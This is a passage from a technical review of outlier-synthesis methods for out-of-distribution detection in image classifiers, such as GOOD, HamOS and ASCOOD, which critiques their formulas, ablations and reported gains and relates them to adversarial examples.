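They also tested the direction of guidance with a classifier trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and a diffusion model trained on all ten. In a two-dimensional plot, images guided uphill moved away from the five known classes, and images guided downhill clustered among them. Such plots can distort distances, but a reversed sign would probably have been obvious.

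### Many guidance strengths instead of a stopping rule

Neither score sets a stopping point for the search, so the guidance strength determines how far the image moves. Weak guidance produces images that look like ordinary members of the class, and strong guidance produces abstract shapes and surreal colours. Gao and colleagues expect both extremes to be poor training samples on their own, so they use a range of strengths.

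For the energy score, GOOD combines five values of ρ with five values of μ, from 0.1 to 5. Generating five images per class for each of the 25 combinations gives 12,500 images for ImageNet-100. For the distance score, GOOD uses seven strengths and 15 images per class, for another 10,500 images. The number of neighbours k hardly matters between 50 and 500.

This variety reduces the need to find one perfect setting, but it doesn't prevent false outliers. The weakest combination, with both strengths at 0.1, contributes 500 images, many of which may still show the class named in the prompt. In BOOD's experiments, training on images that had probably never left their classes made the detector fail completely. GOOD's detector works despite any false outliers in its training data, but Gao and colleagues do not measure what share of the images they make up.

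The method also smooths the classifier's gradient by averaging it over slightly noisy copies of the image. One part of the paper's appendix gives the noise level as 0.1 for CIFAR and 0.001 for ImageNet, but another part gives the reverse.

A guided image takes about 5.7 times as long to generate as an unguided one, so the 23,000 guided images take about as long as 131,000 unguided ones. That is somewhat more than the 100,000 images that Dream-OOD and BOOD generate, but GOOD saves time by not training an encoder aligned with text. Gao and colleagues conclude that GOOD needs a comparable amount of computation or less overall, which seems reasonable, though they don't report a total running time.

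### How much of GOOD's improvement comes from its images

On ImageNet-100, GOOD reached an average FPR95 of 17.7% and an AUROC of 96.3%, compared with 33.9% and 93.3% for NCIS, the next best method. The standard deviation of GOOD's FPR95 over three runs was 0.7 points. Accuracy on the known classes fell by half a point.

But GOOD also changes how the detector scores images at test time. It combines the feature distance D with the energy Ê, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

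score = w · D + (1 − w) · Ê, with w = 1 − exp(−a · KL(q_test ‖ q_ID))

The KL divergence measures how much the distribution of distances in the test set, q_test, differs from that of held-out ID images, q_ID. The larger the divergence, the more the detector relies on the feature distance. With a = 1, for example, the distance gets a weight of 0.10 when the divergence is 0.1 and 0.86 when it is 2.

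The ablation on ImageNet-100 separates the effect of the images from that of the score:

| Training images | Test score | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | Energy | 48.68% | 89.46% |
| Energy guidance only | Energy | 32.23% | 92.29% |
| Feature guidance only | Energy | 32.93% | 91.98% |
| Both kinds | Energy | 30.82% | 92.81% |
| Both kinds | Combined score | 17.70% | 96.28% |

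Training on the guided images lowered FPR95 by 17.9 points, and the new score lowered it by another 13.1. Gao and colleagues say the version with the energy score is the one comparable to Dream-OOD and BOOD. Its FPR95 of 30.8% is lower than Dream-OOD's 38.8%, BOOD's 35.4% and NCIS's 33.9%, but by much less than the headline result suggests.

GOOD also reports that removing either kind of guidance raises FPR95 from 17.7% to over 32%. This exaggerates the effect, because the versions with one kind of guidance also lose the combined score. When all versions use the energy score, adding the second kind improves FPR95 by only 1.4 to 2.1 points. Some of this gain may come from training on more images, since the combined set is probably larger. The two kinds of guidance produce visibly different images, but they seem largely interchangeable for this detector.

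Another problem with the combined score is that its weight depends on the whole test set, so the detector can't score a single image without first collecting others. The appendix describes the comparison as between ID and OOD scores. If the divergence comes from the OOD images alone, the detector uses information about which images are OOD that it would not have in practice.

Choosing the better of two scores for each test set also substantially improves detection for an ordinary classifier trained without outliers. In the paper's results for this classifier, feature distance works better on iNaturalist and Textures, and energy works better on Places and SUN. Taking the better score for each set gives an average FPR95 of 35.0%, compared with 48.7% for energy alone. This 13.7-point reduction is about as large as the one GOOD gets from its combined score, and the resulting average is slightly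 better than BOOD's published 35.4%. On Textures, the ordinary classifier with the distance score reaches 12.9%, better than the full GOOD method's 19.5%.

On CIFAR-100, the size of the generated images considerably affected detection. Gao and colleagues shrink each image to 32 pixels inside the guided process, so the gradient takes the resizing into account. The average FPR95 was 25.7% with a diffusion model that generates images 512 pixels wide and 19.5% with a 128-pixel model. The 128-pixel model did better on every test set except Textures, but with it the detector still accepted 54.9% of the Places365 scenes as in-distribution.

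The ablations don't include images generated from the same prompts without guidance. Such images would mostly show the known classes, so they would probably make poor outliers, as unmoved features did in BOOD's experiment. A more informative control would push the image in random directions with the same strength, to test whether the classifier's gradient finds better outliers or any sufficiently strong disturbance during denoising works as well.

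## Searching feature space without making images: HamOS and its successors

SynOOD and GOOD have to produce an image before they can score an outlier. A search that stays in feature space takes much less compute, so it can run again for every training batch while the classifier is still changing. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li and Zhang, 2025) presents HamOS, which searches this way. HamOS combines a gradient with random movement because Li and Zhang consider the outliers from VOS and NPOS too similar to one another.

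### Starting halfway between two classes

HamOS adds a small projection network to a trained classifier. The network turns each image's features into a vector z of length 1, so all the vectors lie on a sphere. The vectors have 128 dimensions for CIFAR and 256 for ImageNet-1K. The classification layer still predicts the class.

For each class, the method finds the four classes with the closest centres and starts a search halfway to each of them. If the two centres are μ_u and μ_v, the starting point is

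b = (μ_u + μ_v) / ‖μ_u + μ_v‖

To score a point z, HamOS finds its k-th nearest neighbour in each of the two classes, here called u_k and v_k, and averages the two distances:

P(z) = ½ (‖z − u_k‖ + ‖z − v_k‖)

On CIFAR, k is 200 and the method stores 1,000 features per class. On ImageNet-1K, k is 100 but the method stores only 100 features per class, so the k-th nearest neighbour is the furthest one stored.

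The search runs on the potential U = −log P. This potential is unrelated to the classifier's energy score, because it depends only on distances, not on logits. A point far from both classes has a high P and a low U, so moving downhill in U makes a point less ID-like, which is the direction called uphill in the other methods.

### The gradient of the distance score

The gradient of a distance ‖z − u_k‖ is the vector of length 1 that points from u_k to z. Call this vector e_u, and the corresponding one for the other class e_v. By the chain rule,

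∇U = −∇P / P = −(e_u + e_v) / (2P)

Descending U therefore pushes the point directly away from both neighbours, and the push weakens as the point gets further away.

The paper instead multiplies −(e_u + e_v) by exp(−U), which equals P. The correct factor is exp(U)/2, or 1/(2P). The printed gradient has the right direction, but its magnitude grows with distance. The two versions agree at P = 0.71, and at P = 1.41 the printed one is four times too large. As with GOOD's formula, automatic differentiation would avoid the error.

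To see what the gradient does at the start, suppose the two neighbours are the perpendicular vectors u = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0, 1, 0).

| Point | Position | Score P | Potential U |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour u itself | (1, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Midpoint, where the search starts | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 45° from the midpoint, away from both classes | (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
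| Perpendicular to both classes | (0, 0, 1) | 1.41 | −0.35 |

The midpoint is a saddle point, where the potential rises towards either class and falls in directions away from both. There, e_u + e_v points straight out of the sphere, so the gradient has no component along the surface and a plain gradient search starting there would never move. Real classes are less symmetrical, but the gradient along the surface would still often be weak at the start.

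### Adding random momentum

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo solves this by giving the point a random push. It treats the point as a ball rolling without friction over a surface whose height is U. Each round starts by drawing a momentum vector q from a standard Gaussian and removing the part that points off the sphere. Then the method takes three steps of size ε = 0.1, each of which begins with

q := q − (ε/2) · (I − zzᵀ) ∇U(z)

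z := z · cos(ε‖q‖) + (q/‖q‖) · sin(ε‖q‖)

The factor (I − zzᵀ) removes the part of the gradient that points off the sphere, and the second line moves z along a great circle. To finish the step, the method rotates q to keep it tangent to the sphere, then applies the first line again at the new point.

After three steps, HamOS compares the total energy H = U + ½‖q‖² at the start and end of the round. It accepts the new point with probability

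min(1, exp(H_start − H_end))

A ball without friction would keep H exactly constant, so only the errors from taking finite steps can cause a rejection. This test accepts even a point closer to the classes, as long as the ball has lost enough speed on the way up, though Li and Zhang describe it as favouring points with higher scores. Accepting these closer points helps produce outliers at many distances.

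A chain has five rounds, each with new momentum. With four neighbours per class, this gives up to 200 outliers per training batch on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and up to 2,000 on CIFAR-100, which has 100.

### How much the gradient steers

With the published settings, the gradient has little influence on the path. In 128 dimensions, the random momentum has a length of about 11.3, so it contributes about 64 to H. The potential differs by only 0.7 between the top and bottom rows of the table above. In that example, the gradient can change the momentum by at most about 0.4 per round, roughly 3% of its length. Each round is therefore close to a random walk along a great circle.

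Each round also moves the point very far, because each of its three steps turns the point by about 1.13 radians. That adds up to 3.4 radians, slightly more than half a circle. Taken literally, these numbers mean the first round carries the point almost to the opposite side of the sphere, and the second brings it most of the way back. This doesn't fit the paper's plots, which show outliers between the classes, so the released code may scale the momentum differently.

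Running the chain longer would not make the gradient matter more. In the long run, the chain visits points in proportion to P, but nearly all of a 128-dimensional sphere is almost perpendicular to any given point, and P varies too little to counteract this. A chain that ran long enough would mostly produce points about 1.41 away from both classes, much like points drawn at random from the sphere.

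Li and Zhang also tested other samplers. Four methods that use the gradient all gave better detection than a random walk. They conclude that the distance score is the crucial component, but the random walk also uses that score, in its acceptance test. The comparison is better evidence that detection improves because of the gradient, or because gradient methods can make longer moves without having them rejected. Testing random moves as long as HamOS's would show which of the two matters.

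### Keeping outliers out of the known classes

The potential covers only two classes, so a path could end inside a third. HamOS guards against this with a second test. For every class, it averages exp(κ z_i·z) over the stored features z_i, with κ = 2, and then divides by the sum over all classes to get class probabilities. If p_max(z) is the largest of these, a new point passes only if

p_max(z) < e^δ · p_max(b)

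where b is the midpoint from which the chain started. With the margin δ set to 0.1, the new point's largest probability can be at most 10.5% higher than the midpoint's.

This limit is strict near the start. Suppose ten classes have perpendicular centres and all their features lie at those centres. The largest class probability is then 0.45 at a centre and 0.25 at the midpoint between two centres, and the limit is 0.28. A point moving from the midpoint straight towards one of those two centres reaches the limit after only about 4°.

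The test's weakness is that it judges points against the midpoint, which may itself be ID-like. If two classes overlap so much that their midpoint lies among real examples, other points that are just as ID-like also pass. HamOS makes this more likely by pairing each class with its closest neighbours. On CIFAR-10, the class centres were about 86° apart on average, so the midpoint of a typical pair was about 43° from each centre. Test images were on average 35° from the centre of their own class. The midpoint is therefore only slightly further from each centre than a typical image is, although in so many dimensions it may still lie in a direction where the class has no members.

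### Training on the outliers, and another sign problem

Li and Zhang fine-tune the network for 20 epochs with three losses. The first is ordinary cross-entropy on the classification layer. The second comes from CIDER, an earlier method that draws each class together on the sphere and spreads the classes apart. The third applies to the synthetic outliers and has a weight of 0.1:

L_out = mean over outliers z of [(1/K) Σ_j log p_j(z)], where p_j is the softmax of z·μ_j / τ

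Outlier exposure uses almost the same expression with a minus sign in front. Without that sign, the loss for two classes is −0.69 when the probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) and −1.52 when they are (0.95, 0.05). Minimising the loss as printed would therefore make the network assign each outlier confidently to one class.

A minus sign is probably missing, but Li and Zhang also describe the goal as minimising the product of the class probabilities, which has the same problem because the probabilities must add up to 1. As with SynOOD, the released code would show which sign the method uses.

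The trained network seems to behave as intended. Across five OOD test sets, the average angle between an unfamiliar image and the nearest class centre was 79° with HamOS, which is almost perpendicular, compared with 71° with NPOS and 59° with CIDER. The known classes stayed about as compact with HamOS as with CIDER.

### Modest gains on larger datasets

HamOS detects OOD inputs by their distance to the k-th nearest ID feature. The table shows the average FPR95 that Li and Zhang report for networks fine-tuned with several methods. PALM, like CIDER, shapes the ID features without using outliers.

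| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 42.4% | 58.6% | 46.0% |
| NPOS | 14.4% | 51.4% | 50.4% |
| PALM | 32.3% | 55.1% | 45.6% |
| CIDER | 16.3% | 49.6% | 46.3% |
| HamOS | 10.5% | 46.7% | 44.6% |

The paper reports that HamOS improves FPR95 by 27.17% on CIFAR-10 and 5.96% on CIFAR-100, but these are relative reductions. In percentage points, HamOS beats NPOS by 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and CIDER by 3.0 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, the stated 2.98% improvement over VOS is 1.4 points, and the lead over PALM is only one point.

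The CIFAR-100 gain is not large compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.4 points for HamOS and 1.8 for CIDER. VOS varied far more on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 21 points, so its average there is unreliable.

CIDER is the most useful comparison because HamOS uses the same loss for the ID data. Compared with CIDER, HamOS lowered FPR95 by 5.8, 3.0 and 1.7 points on the three datasets. HamOS also continues to train the classification layer, which could explain some of the improvement. But when Li and Zhang tried several losses for the ID features on CIFAR-10, adding the outliers improved detection with each one. This makes it fairly likely that the outliers help, at least on the smallest dataset.

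Accuracy fell by only about half a point on both CIFAR datasets. Synthesis took about as long as with VOS and NPOS, though it was faster than NPOS on ImageNet-1K.

HamOS had mixed results on near-OOD inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, it beat all the other methods at rejecting images from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, no method was clearly the best, which is disappointing because HamOS places its outliers between neighbouring classes.

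The score used at test time again mattered more than the choice of outliers. When Li and Zhang replaced the distance score on ImageNet-1K with Scale, which rescales the network's internal activations before computing the energy, HamOS's FPR95 fell 19 points, from 44.6% to 25.6%. All the training methods in the table are within six points of one another.

### GCOS: fixing how strange an outlier should be

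*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, whose method is called GCOS, does without a gradient. It starts from the centre μ of a class and moves in a straight line:

z = μ + α · v

The direction v comes from principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the features vary along each. GCOS skips the leading directions that explain about 90% of the variance and moves along the remaining ones. Real features vary little along these remaining directions, so a short move produces an unlikely point.

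GCOS uses held-out ID examples to choose the distance α. It scores each example by its squared distance from the class centre, scaled by the variance in each direction. It then uses binary search to find the values of α that would put the outlier's score at the 95th and 99th percentiles of these scores, and picks α at random between them. This is meant to avoid outliers that are either inseparable from real features or trivially easy to distinguish from them.

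This is a clear stopping rule, which most gradient methods lack. But the score alone does not determine how hard an outlier is, and GCOS's two ways of choosing v show why. The first uses one low-variance direction at a time. Along a direction with variance λ, the score is α²/λ, so reaching a score of q requires

α = √(qλ)

If the features were Gaussian in 512 dimensions, the two percentiles would be about 566 and 589. The outlier would then lie about 24 standard deviations out along a single direction, where real features rarely go beyond three or four. Its total score would be fairly ordinary, but a network that uses that direction at all could easily detect it.

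The second way averages all the low-variance directions into one. If there were 400 such directions with equal variance, reaching the same score would require a shift of only 1.2 standard deviations in each. No single coordinate would look unusual, so this outlier should be much harder to detect. However, the outliers lack variety, because all those for a class lie on one line through its centre.

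The paper reports better near-OOD detection than earlier methods when all use the energy score. It also argues that far-OOD tests, such as rejecting textures with a classifier of everyday objects, have received too much attention, because mistakes between closely related categories are more likely in practice.

### PGOS: learning where to explore

In *Learning to Explore*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise VOS, NPOS and HamOS for relying on fixed rules about distance or density. Their method, PGOS, uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to move through a latent space and collect outliers. It works on graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds, and decodes each outlier into an artificial graph for training the detector. Its training graphs have no class labels, so the method first groups them into clusters.

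At each step, the agent sees its current position and chooses a displacement. If it is at distance d from the centre of a cluster with radius r, it receives the penalty

−(1 − (d − r)/δ)² when d < r + δ, and 0 otherwise

where δ is a safety margin. The penalty is −1 at the cluster's edge, −0.25 halfway through the margin and 0 beyond it. Adding up the penalties for all clusters gives the total reward. A hard outer limit keeps the agent from wandering off. If a step would take it further from the overall centre than the most distant training graph, the method puts it back on that boundary.

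The reward is the same everywhere outside the margins, so it doesn't guide the agent within the permitted region. A second rule sets a target for how random the agent's movements should be. This target is highest when the distance to the nearest cluster centre equals the average cluster radius, and falls to 14% of the maximum at three times that distance. The agent therefore explores most widely near the edges of clusters, where Sun and colleagues expect the most informative outliers.

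PGOS relies on fixed rules more than its description suggests. The agent learns how to move, but a distance-based formula still defines which places are good, and the reward doesn't depend on the detector's mistakes. A simpler method would be to draw random points within the outer limit and discard those inside the margins. Comparing PGOS with this method would show whether the learned policy adds anything.

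The cluster radius is also sensitive to outliers. It is the distance from the centre to the most distant member, so a single unusual graph can enlarge a cluster until it covers the gap separating it from its neighbours. Sun and colleagues tested PGOS on 25 benchmarks and report the best result on 12 of them, while earlier methods did at least as well on the other 13.

### Optimal transport: a smooth score without a gradient search

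SBOG, the random-draw alternative to BOOD, uses a smoother score than HamOS. HamOS's score uses one neighbour in each of two classes, so its gradient can change abruptly when another feature becomes the k-th nearest. SBOG's score uses all the ID features, an idea that comes from optimal transport, which measures how much work it takes to move probability from one place to another.

If the cost d is the squared distance, the gradient of the score is

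∇S(z) = 2 (z − Σ_i w_i z_i), where w_i = exp(−d(z, z_i)/ε) / Σ_j exp(−d(z, z_j)/ε)

The score's gradient points away from a weighted average of the ID features, with most of the weight on those nearby. This would suit a gradient search, but Sun and Liu use the score only to choose starting features and to select among the random candidates around them. They keep the highest-scoring usable candidate, which must score above a threshold.

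Sun and Liu also tested whether a simpler score would pick equally good starting features. Their score led to usable candidates 49% of the time, compared with 28% for nearest-neighbour distance and 27% for a standard density estimate. The gap over the density estimate is puzzling because, with squared distance as the transport cost, their score ranks points in exactly the same order as a Gaussian density estimate with matching smoothing. The advantage must come from a different cost or a different amount of smoothing, so it may not reflect a benefit of optimal transport itself.

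The score is easier to assess in their experiments on time series, such as sensor readings from a water treatment plant. In these experiments, they changed only how an existing anomaly detector, CARLA, makes outliers. The table gives the F1 score averaged over five datasets. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found.

| Outliers used in CARLA | Average F1 |
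|---|---|
| Random | 0.340 |
| CARLA's own | 0.362 |
| Chosen by nearest-neighbour distance | 0.390 |
| Chosen by density estimate | 0.393 |
| SBOG | 0.432 |

This is good evidence that the placement of outliers matters, because the rest of the detector stays the same.

### ARES: leaving the boundary region

Most of these methods look for outliers near the known classes. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025) argue in *ARES* that outliers made near the boundary look too much like ID data to represent real unfamiliar inputs, and that a method should instead generate them as far away as possible.

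ARES has four stages:

- Escape mixes each training image with pictures of fractals, which are intricate repeating patterns. The mixed image keeps its original class label.
- Expansion takes the features of two mixed images and averages them with random weights.
- Estimation fits a single Gaussian to the averaged features of all classes and keeps outliers from its least likely region.
- Divergence trains the classifier to give the mixed images and the outliers different distributions of energy scores.

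On CIFAR-10, ARES reached an average FPR95 of 8.6%, compared with 9.0% for Dream-OOD, 19.2% for NPOS and 32.3% for VOS. On CIFAR-100, it reached 38.1%, compared with 42.4% for Dream-OOD. These are good results, but they don't show that distant outliers are better.

One reason is that Escape changes the ID training images as well as the outliers. Mixing images with fractals is already known to improve OOD detection without any outliers. Jung and colleagues removed one stage at a time, using CIFAR-10 as the ID data and LSUN scenes as the only OOD set. FPR95 rose from 6.0% to 11.3% without Escape, to 7.1% without Expansion and to 6.8% without Estimation. Escape matters most, but the experiment can't distinguish the effect of better training images from that of more distant outliers. The effects of the other two stages are too small to interpret, because the full method's result on this test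 set varies between 4.8% and 6.1% across the paper's tables.

ARES was also trained for 500 epochs, while most of the methods it was compared with used about 100. When Jung and colleagues trained ARES for 100 epochs, its average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 13.5%, which still beats NPOS, but not Dream-OOD.

ARES's outliers are also probably not as far away as intended. Expansion averages pairs of features, so each new feature lies between two original ones. With the weights used in the paper, the averaged features have only 60% of the original variance in every direction. If we draw 10,000 points from a 128-dimensional Gaussian with this variance, even the rarest 128 start at about 10.0 original standard deviations from the overall mean, while a typical mixed image is at 11.3. So Expansion may mainly fill the gaps between classes, which is close to what HamOS tries to do. Jung and colleagues support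 their account with two-dimensional plots, which have the same weakness as GOOD's.

### Are the hardest outliers the most useful?

Sun and Liu provide the most direct evidence on distance. They varied the threshold that a candidate's score must reach while keeping the same encoder. A higher threshold forces the outliers further from the ID data. Their results are again averages over the time-series datasets.

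| Threshold setting | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 0.387 | 0.409 | 0.430 | 0.432 | 0.422 | 0.384 |

Detection was best at a fairly high threshold and dropped on both sides. Outliers too close to the ID data were about as bad as outliers too far from it. This supports the idea behind GCOS and counts against using either the hardest possible outliers or the most distant ones. Reduced variety may have contributed to the drop at the top end, because at 0.99 about 5% of the starting features no longer produced any usable candidate.

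The evidence that variety itself helps is weaker. Li and Zhang show that HamOS's outliers cover a wider range of scores than those of VOS and NPOS, and attribute its better detection partly to this. But HamOS also differs from NPOS in its starting points, its loss and the average distance of its outliers from the ID data. A cleaner experiment would keep the outliers' average score fixed and change only the spread.

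There is still a good theoretical reason to prefer a varied set of outliers. Under the VOS loss, the training signal from an outlier is proportional to q, the probability the network assigns to its being ID. An outlier with q = 0.9 therefore has 90 times as much influence as one with q = 0.01. This makes the easy outliers in a varied set nearly harmless, and training focuses on the hard ones without a separate selection step. Hard outliers become easy as training proceeds, and a varied set is more likely to contain some that are still useful.

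A set chosen only for hardness has no such protection, because the points with the highest q are also the most likely to be false outliers.

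## Pixel-space outliers and adversarial examples

A developer can follow an outlier score's gradient without a generator or a model of the feature space, by computing the gradient with respect to the pixels and changing the image directly. Most adversarial attacks also change pixels this way, but an attacker who alters a picture of a cat still labels it a cat, whereas a developer generating outliers labels it as no longer a cat. The table compares uses of such a gradient by what they change and how the result is labeled.

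| Use | What moves | Label in training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The pixels of an ID image | The original class |
| Pixel-space outlier | The pixels of an ID image or an existing outlier | Unknown |
| Latent outlier | A latent code, which a decoder turns into an image | Unknown |
| On-manifold adversarial example | A latent code, which a decoder turns into an image | The original class |

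The "manifold" in the last row is the set of realistic images, pictured as a thin curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, show that a classifier can fail on altered images that look the same as the originals. They lowered the logit of the true class while changing no pixel by more than 8/255, which reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.39% to 0.11%. An ordinary attack, which raises the classification loss, reduced it to 0.12%.

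When the classifier gives the seed's true class y a probability close to 1, nearly all of the energy gradient is −∇f_y, so energy ascent in pixel space starts out almost the same as this adversarial attack. If the search stops early and the result is labeled "unknown", the classifier learns to reject an image that still clearly shows class y.

### What a decoder removes from the gradient

Suppose a decoder turns the code z into the image x = G(z), and let J be the matrix of derivatives ∂x/∂z, with a row for each pixel and a column for each latent coordinate. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, the chain rule gives Jᵀg as the gradient with respect to the code. A small latent step of size a then changes the image by

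Δx ≈ a · J Jᵀ g

whereas a pixel step changes it by a · g. Whatever g is, the latent step can only combine the columns of J, which are the changes that the decoder can produce at that point.

This restriction can be severe. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) uses a decoder with 8 latent coordinates for MNIST digits of 784 pixels, so a small latent step can reach at most 8 independent directions in pixel space. If g pointed in a random direction, only about 1% of its squared length would lie in those directions. The paper's method makes outliers by moving digits in the other 776 directions, which a small latent step cannot reach.

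The usual argument for latent search follows from this. A decoder trained on real images would not produce most of the pixel patterns that make up imperceptible noise, so the search has to change something visible instead. Researchers rely on the same argument when they make counterfactual explanations, which are minimally altered images that show what would change a classifier's prediction. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) distinguishes these images from adversarial attacks because they focus on changes that people can understand, and lists several methods that use generative models to stay near real images.

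The formula also reveals a weakness in the argument. A decoder might use a separate latent coordinate for each of three patterns in an image: the object's shape, a faint texture and a noise pattern. It would respond more strongly to some of these coordinates than to others.

| Pattern | Pixel change per unit of latent movement | Slope of the score | Change after a pixel step | Change after a latent step |
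|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 1 | 1a | 1a |
| Faint texture | 0.1 | 100 | 100a | 1a |
| Noise | 0 | 100 | 100a | 0 |

The decoder blocks the noise completely and reduces the change in texture by a factor of 100, because J appears twice in the formula. But the classifier is so sensitive to texture that texture still accounts for 100 of the 101 units of increase in the score. A search that stops at a score threshold will stop long before the shape has changed much.

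### Adversarial examples that a decoder can produce

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested both halves of this argument. One of their datasets, FONTS, consists of letters from 1,000 fonts that they shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. Because they wrote the program that makes these images, they had an exact decoder. They attacked test images in pixel space and then searched for the closest image the decoder could produce. The closest image was almost always the original, so the attack had moved nearly at right angles to the manifold. A latent search cannot make such changes, which supports the claim that a decoder blocks ordinary adversarial noise.

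They then looked for adversarial examples on the manifold by choosing a latent change ζ to

maximise L(G(z + ζ), y), with no coordinate of ζ above 0.3 in size

where L is the classification loss. This is loss ascent in latent space with a limit on distance, and it stops when the predicted label changes. Such examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, but they existed on every dataset. Some of the changes had a clear meaning, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

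To count as adversarial, an image x′ must get the wrong prediction while its original class y remains the most probable one:

p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′) for every other class y′

Here p is the true probability, which nobody can compute for real photographs. Stutz and colleagues get around this by training a separate decoder for each class and assuming that everything a decoder produces belongs to its class. This assumption can fail, since a decoder for the digit 5 could produce an image that most people would read as a 6.

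Stutz and colleagues also trained classifiers on these images with their original labels. This made the classifiers considerably more accurate on FONTS, particularly when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on handwritten characters and faded on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where the learned decoders matched the data less well. In these experiments, a gradient search through a decoder found hard but valid members of the known classes. An outlier method could run much the same search but label the results "unknown", which would train the classifier to reject valid members of those classes.

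The images in these experiments were small and mostly greyscale, and on photographs of faces most of the on-manifold examples did not look very realistic. The search also stayed closer to its seeds than it probably should when generating outliers. The experiments therefore show that false outliers can occur even with a decoder, but not how often the methods described earlier produce them.

Later work treats the same update as both an attack on a classifier and an explanation of its predictions. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) moves a latent code along the gradient of a classifier's output until the decoded image gets the desired prediction. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes generative attacks as a way to restrict the search for adversarial examples to the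 data manifold.

Even this restriction is only approximate, because a decoder can turn some codes into unrealistic images. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) points out that ordinary gradient steps in latent space can leave the data manifold. It proposes measuring distance in latent space with a decoder that models its own uncertainty. *ACAT* (2023) found that an earlier method, which took one latent gradient step to remove the signs of a lesion from a brain scan, sometimes produced images that were unrealistic or very different from the original scan.

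### Adversarial Outlier Exposure: pulling outliers in

The risk of a false outlier comes from starting with an ID image. Botschen and colleagues avoid most of it by starting with images that are already outliers and making them harder to reject. Their method, Adversarial Outlier Exposure, draws about 10,000 images from BigGAN, a generator that they use with unusually large random codes so that it produces strange pictures. During training, each outlier takes one signed step down the energy gradient:

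x := x − ε · sign(∇E(x))

The classifier then learns to assign equal probability to every class for this altered image, as in ordinary outlier exposure. The classifier's weakness to meaningless pixel changes is useful here because the step lowers the outlier's energy without turning it into a picture of an ID class, such as a cat, so the label "unknown" stays correct. Botschen and colleagues found that the altered images did not resemble ID data even when their energies were similar to those of ID data.

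The method can also take much larger steps than an attacker could. Its step size ε is 0.5, about 16 times the 8/255 limit of Zhu and colleagues if both use pixel values between 0 and 1.

Botschen and colleagues fine-tuned a trained network for ten epochs and averaged the results over eight OOD test sets. All rows in the table use the energy score.

| Training | FPR95 on CIFAR-10 | FPR95 on CIFAR-100 |
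|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 43.7% | 47.5% |
| Unaltered BigGAN outliers | 28.9% | 42.4% |
| BigGAN outliers with Gaussian noise | 16.3% | 31.2% |
| BigGAN outliers after the energy step | 16.0% | 24.7% |

The noise control is more informative than most comparisons in this field because only the direction of the change should differ. On CIFAR-10, noise achieved almost all of the improvement over unaltered outliers. On CIFAR-100, it achieved 11.2 of the 17.7 points of improvement, and the gradient added the other 6.5. As the paper writes it, the noise has a variance of 0.5, so it changes the image about 40% more than the signed step does. The gradient's advantage is therefore not due to a larger change.

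However, two of the eight test sets are pure noise, which may favour any method that trains on noisy outliers. The paper's error bars show variation between test sets, not between training runs. On CIFAR-10, a detector that measures distance from the class averages in feature space reached 17.0% without using outliers, nearly as good as Adversarial Outlier Exposure.

Stronger attacks that took several smaller steps instead of one found images with lower energy but consistently gave worse detection. This agrees with Sun and Liu's finding that the hardest outliers are not the most useful. Botschen and colleagues also tried raising the energy of ID images while training the classifier to keep accepting them, which made detection considerably worse.

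Accuracy on the known classes fell by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100 compared with training without outliers. The classifier also became better at rejecting outliers that an attacker had altered. With ordinary outlier exposure, large enough alterations brought AUROC below 50% on some test sets, but Adversarial Outlier Exposure prevented this.

### ASCOOD: erasing the object while raising its logit

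ASCOOD starts with ID images but moves them in an unexpected direction. Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, computes the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to the pixels, keeps the largest 10% or so of its values and adds them to the image:

x′ = x + a · A, where A is the gradient ∇f_y(x) with its small values set to zero

Adding this gradient raises the true class's logit, which lowers the energy of a confidently classified image and makes the classifier more certain of the class. But the largest gradient values tend to lie on the object that defines the class, so a large step damages the object while leaving much of the background intact. Training then pushes the classifier towards assigning equal probabilities to all classes on the altered image.

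The starting points and energy directions of the methods can be compared as follows:

| Method | Starting point | Direction in energy | Why the result should be an outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2018 GAN method of Neal and colleagues | ID image | Up | The classifier no longer recognises a class |
| Adversarial Outlier Exposure | Existing outlier | Down | It was an outlier from the start |
| ASCOOD | ID image | Down | The step has damaged the object |

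Regmi also tried subtracting the gradient, which is close to energy ascent in pixel space. On car models, with unfamiliar models as the OOD data, subtraction gave an FPR95 of 60.2% and addition gave 40.8%. An ordinary classifier with what appears to be the same detection score got 56.3%, so subtracting the gradient from ID images did not help there. On aircraft, FPR95 was similar (50.2% for subtraction and 47.9% for addition), but addition had a higher AUROC (89.8% compared with 83.6%). These results fit the concern that energy ascent in pixel space produces adversarial examples, although Regmi attributes them to subtraction making the outliers too easy.

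### When the gradient helps ASCOOD

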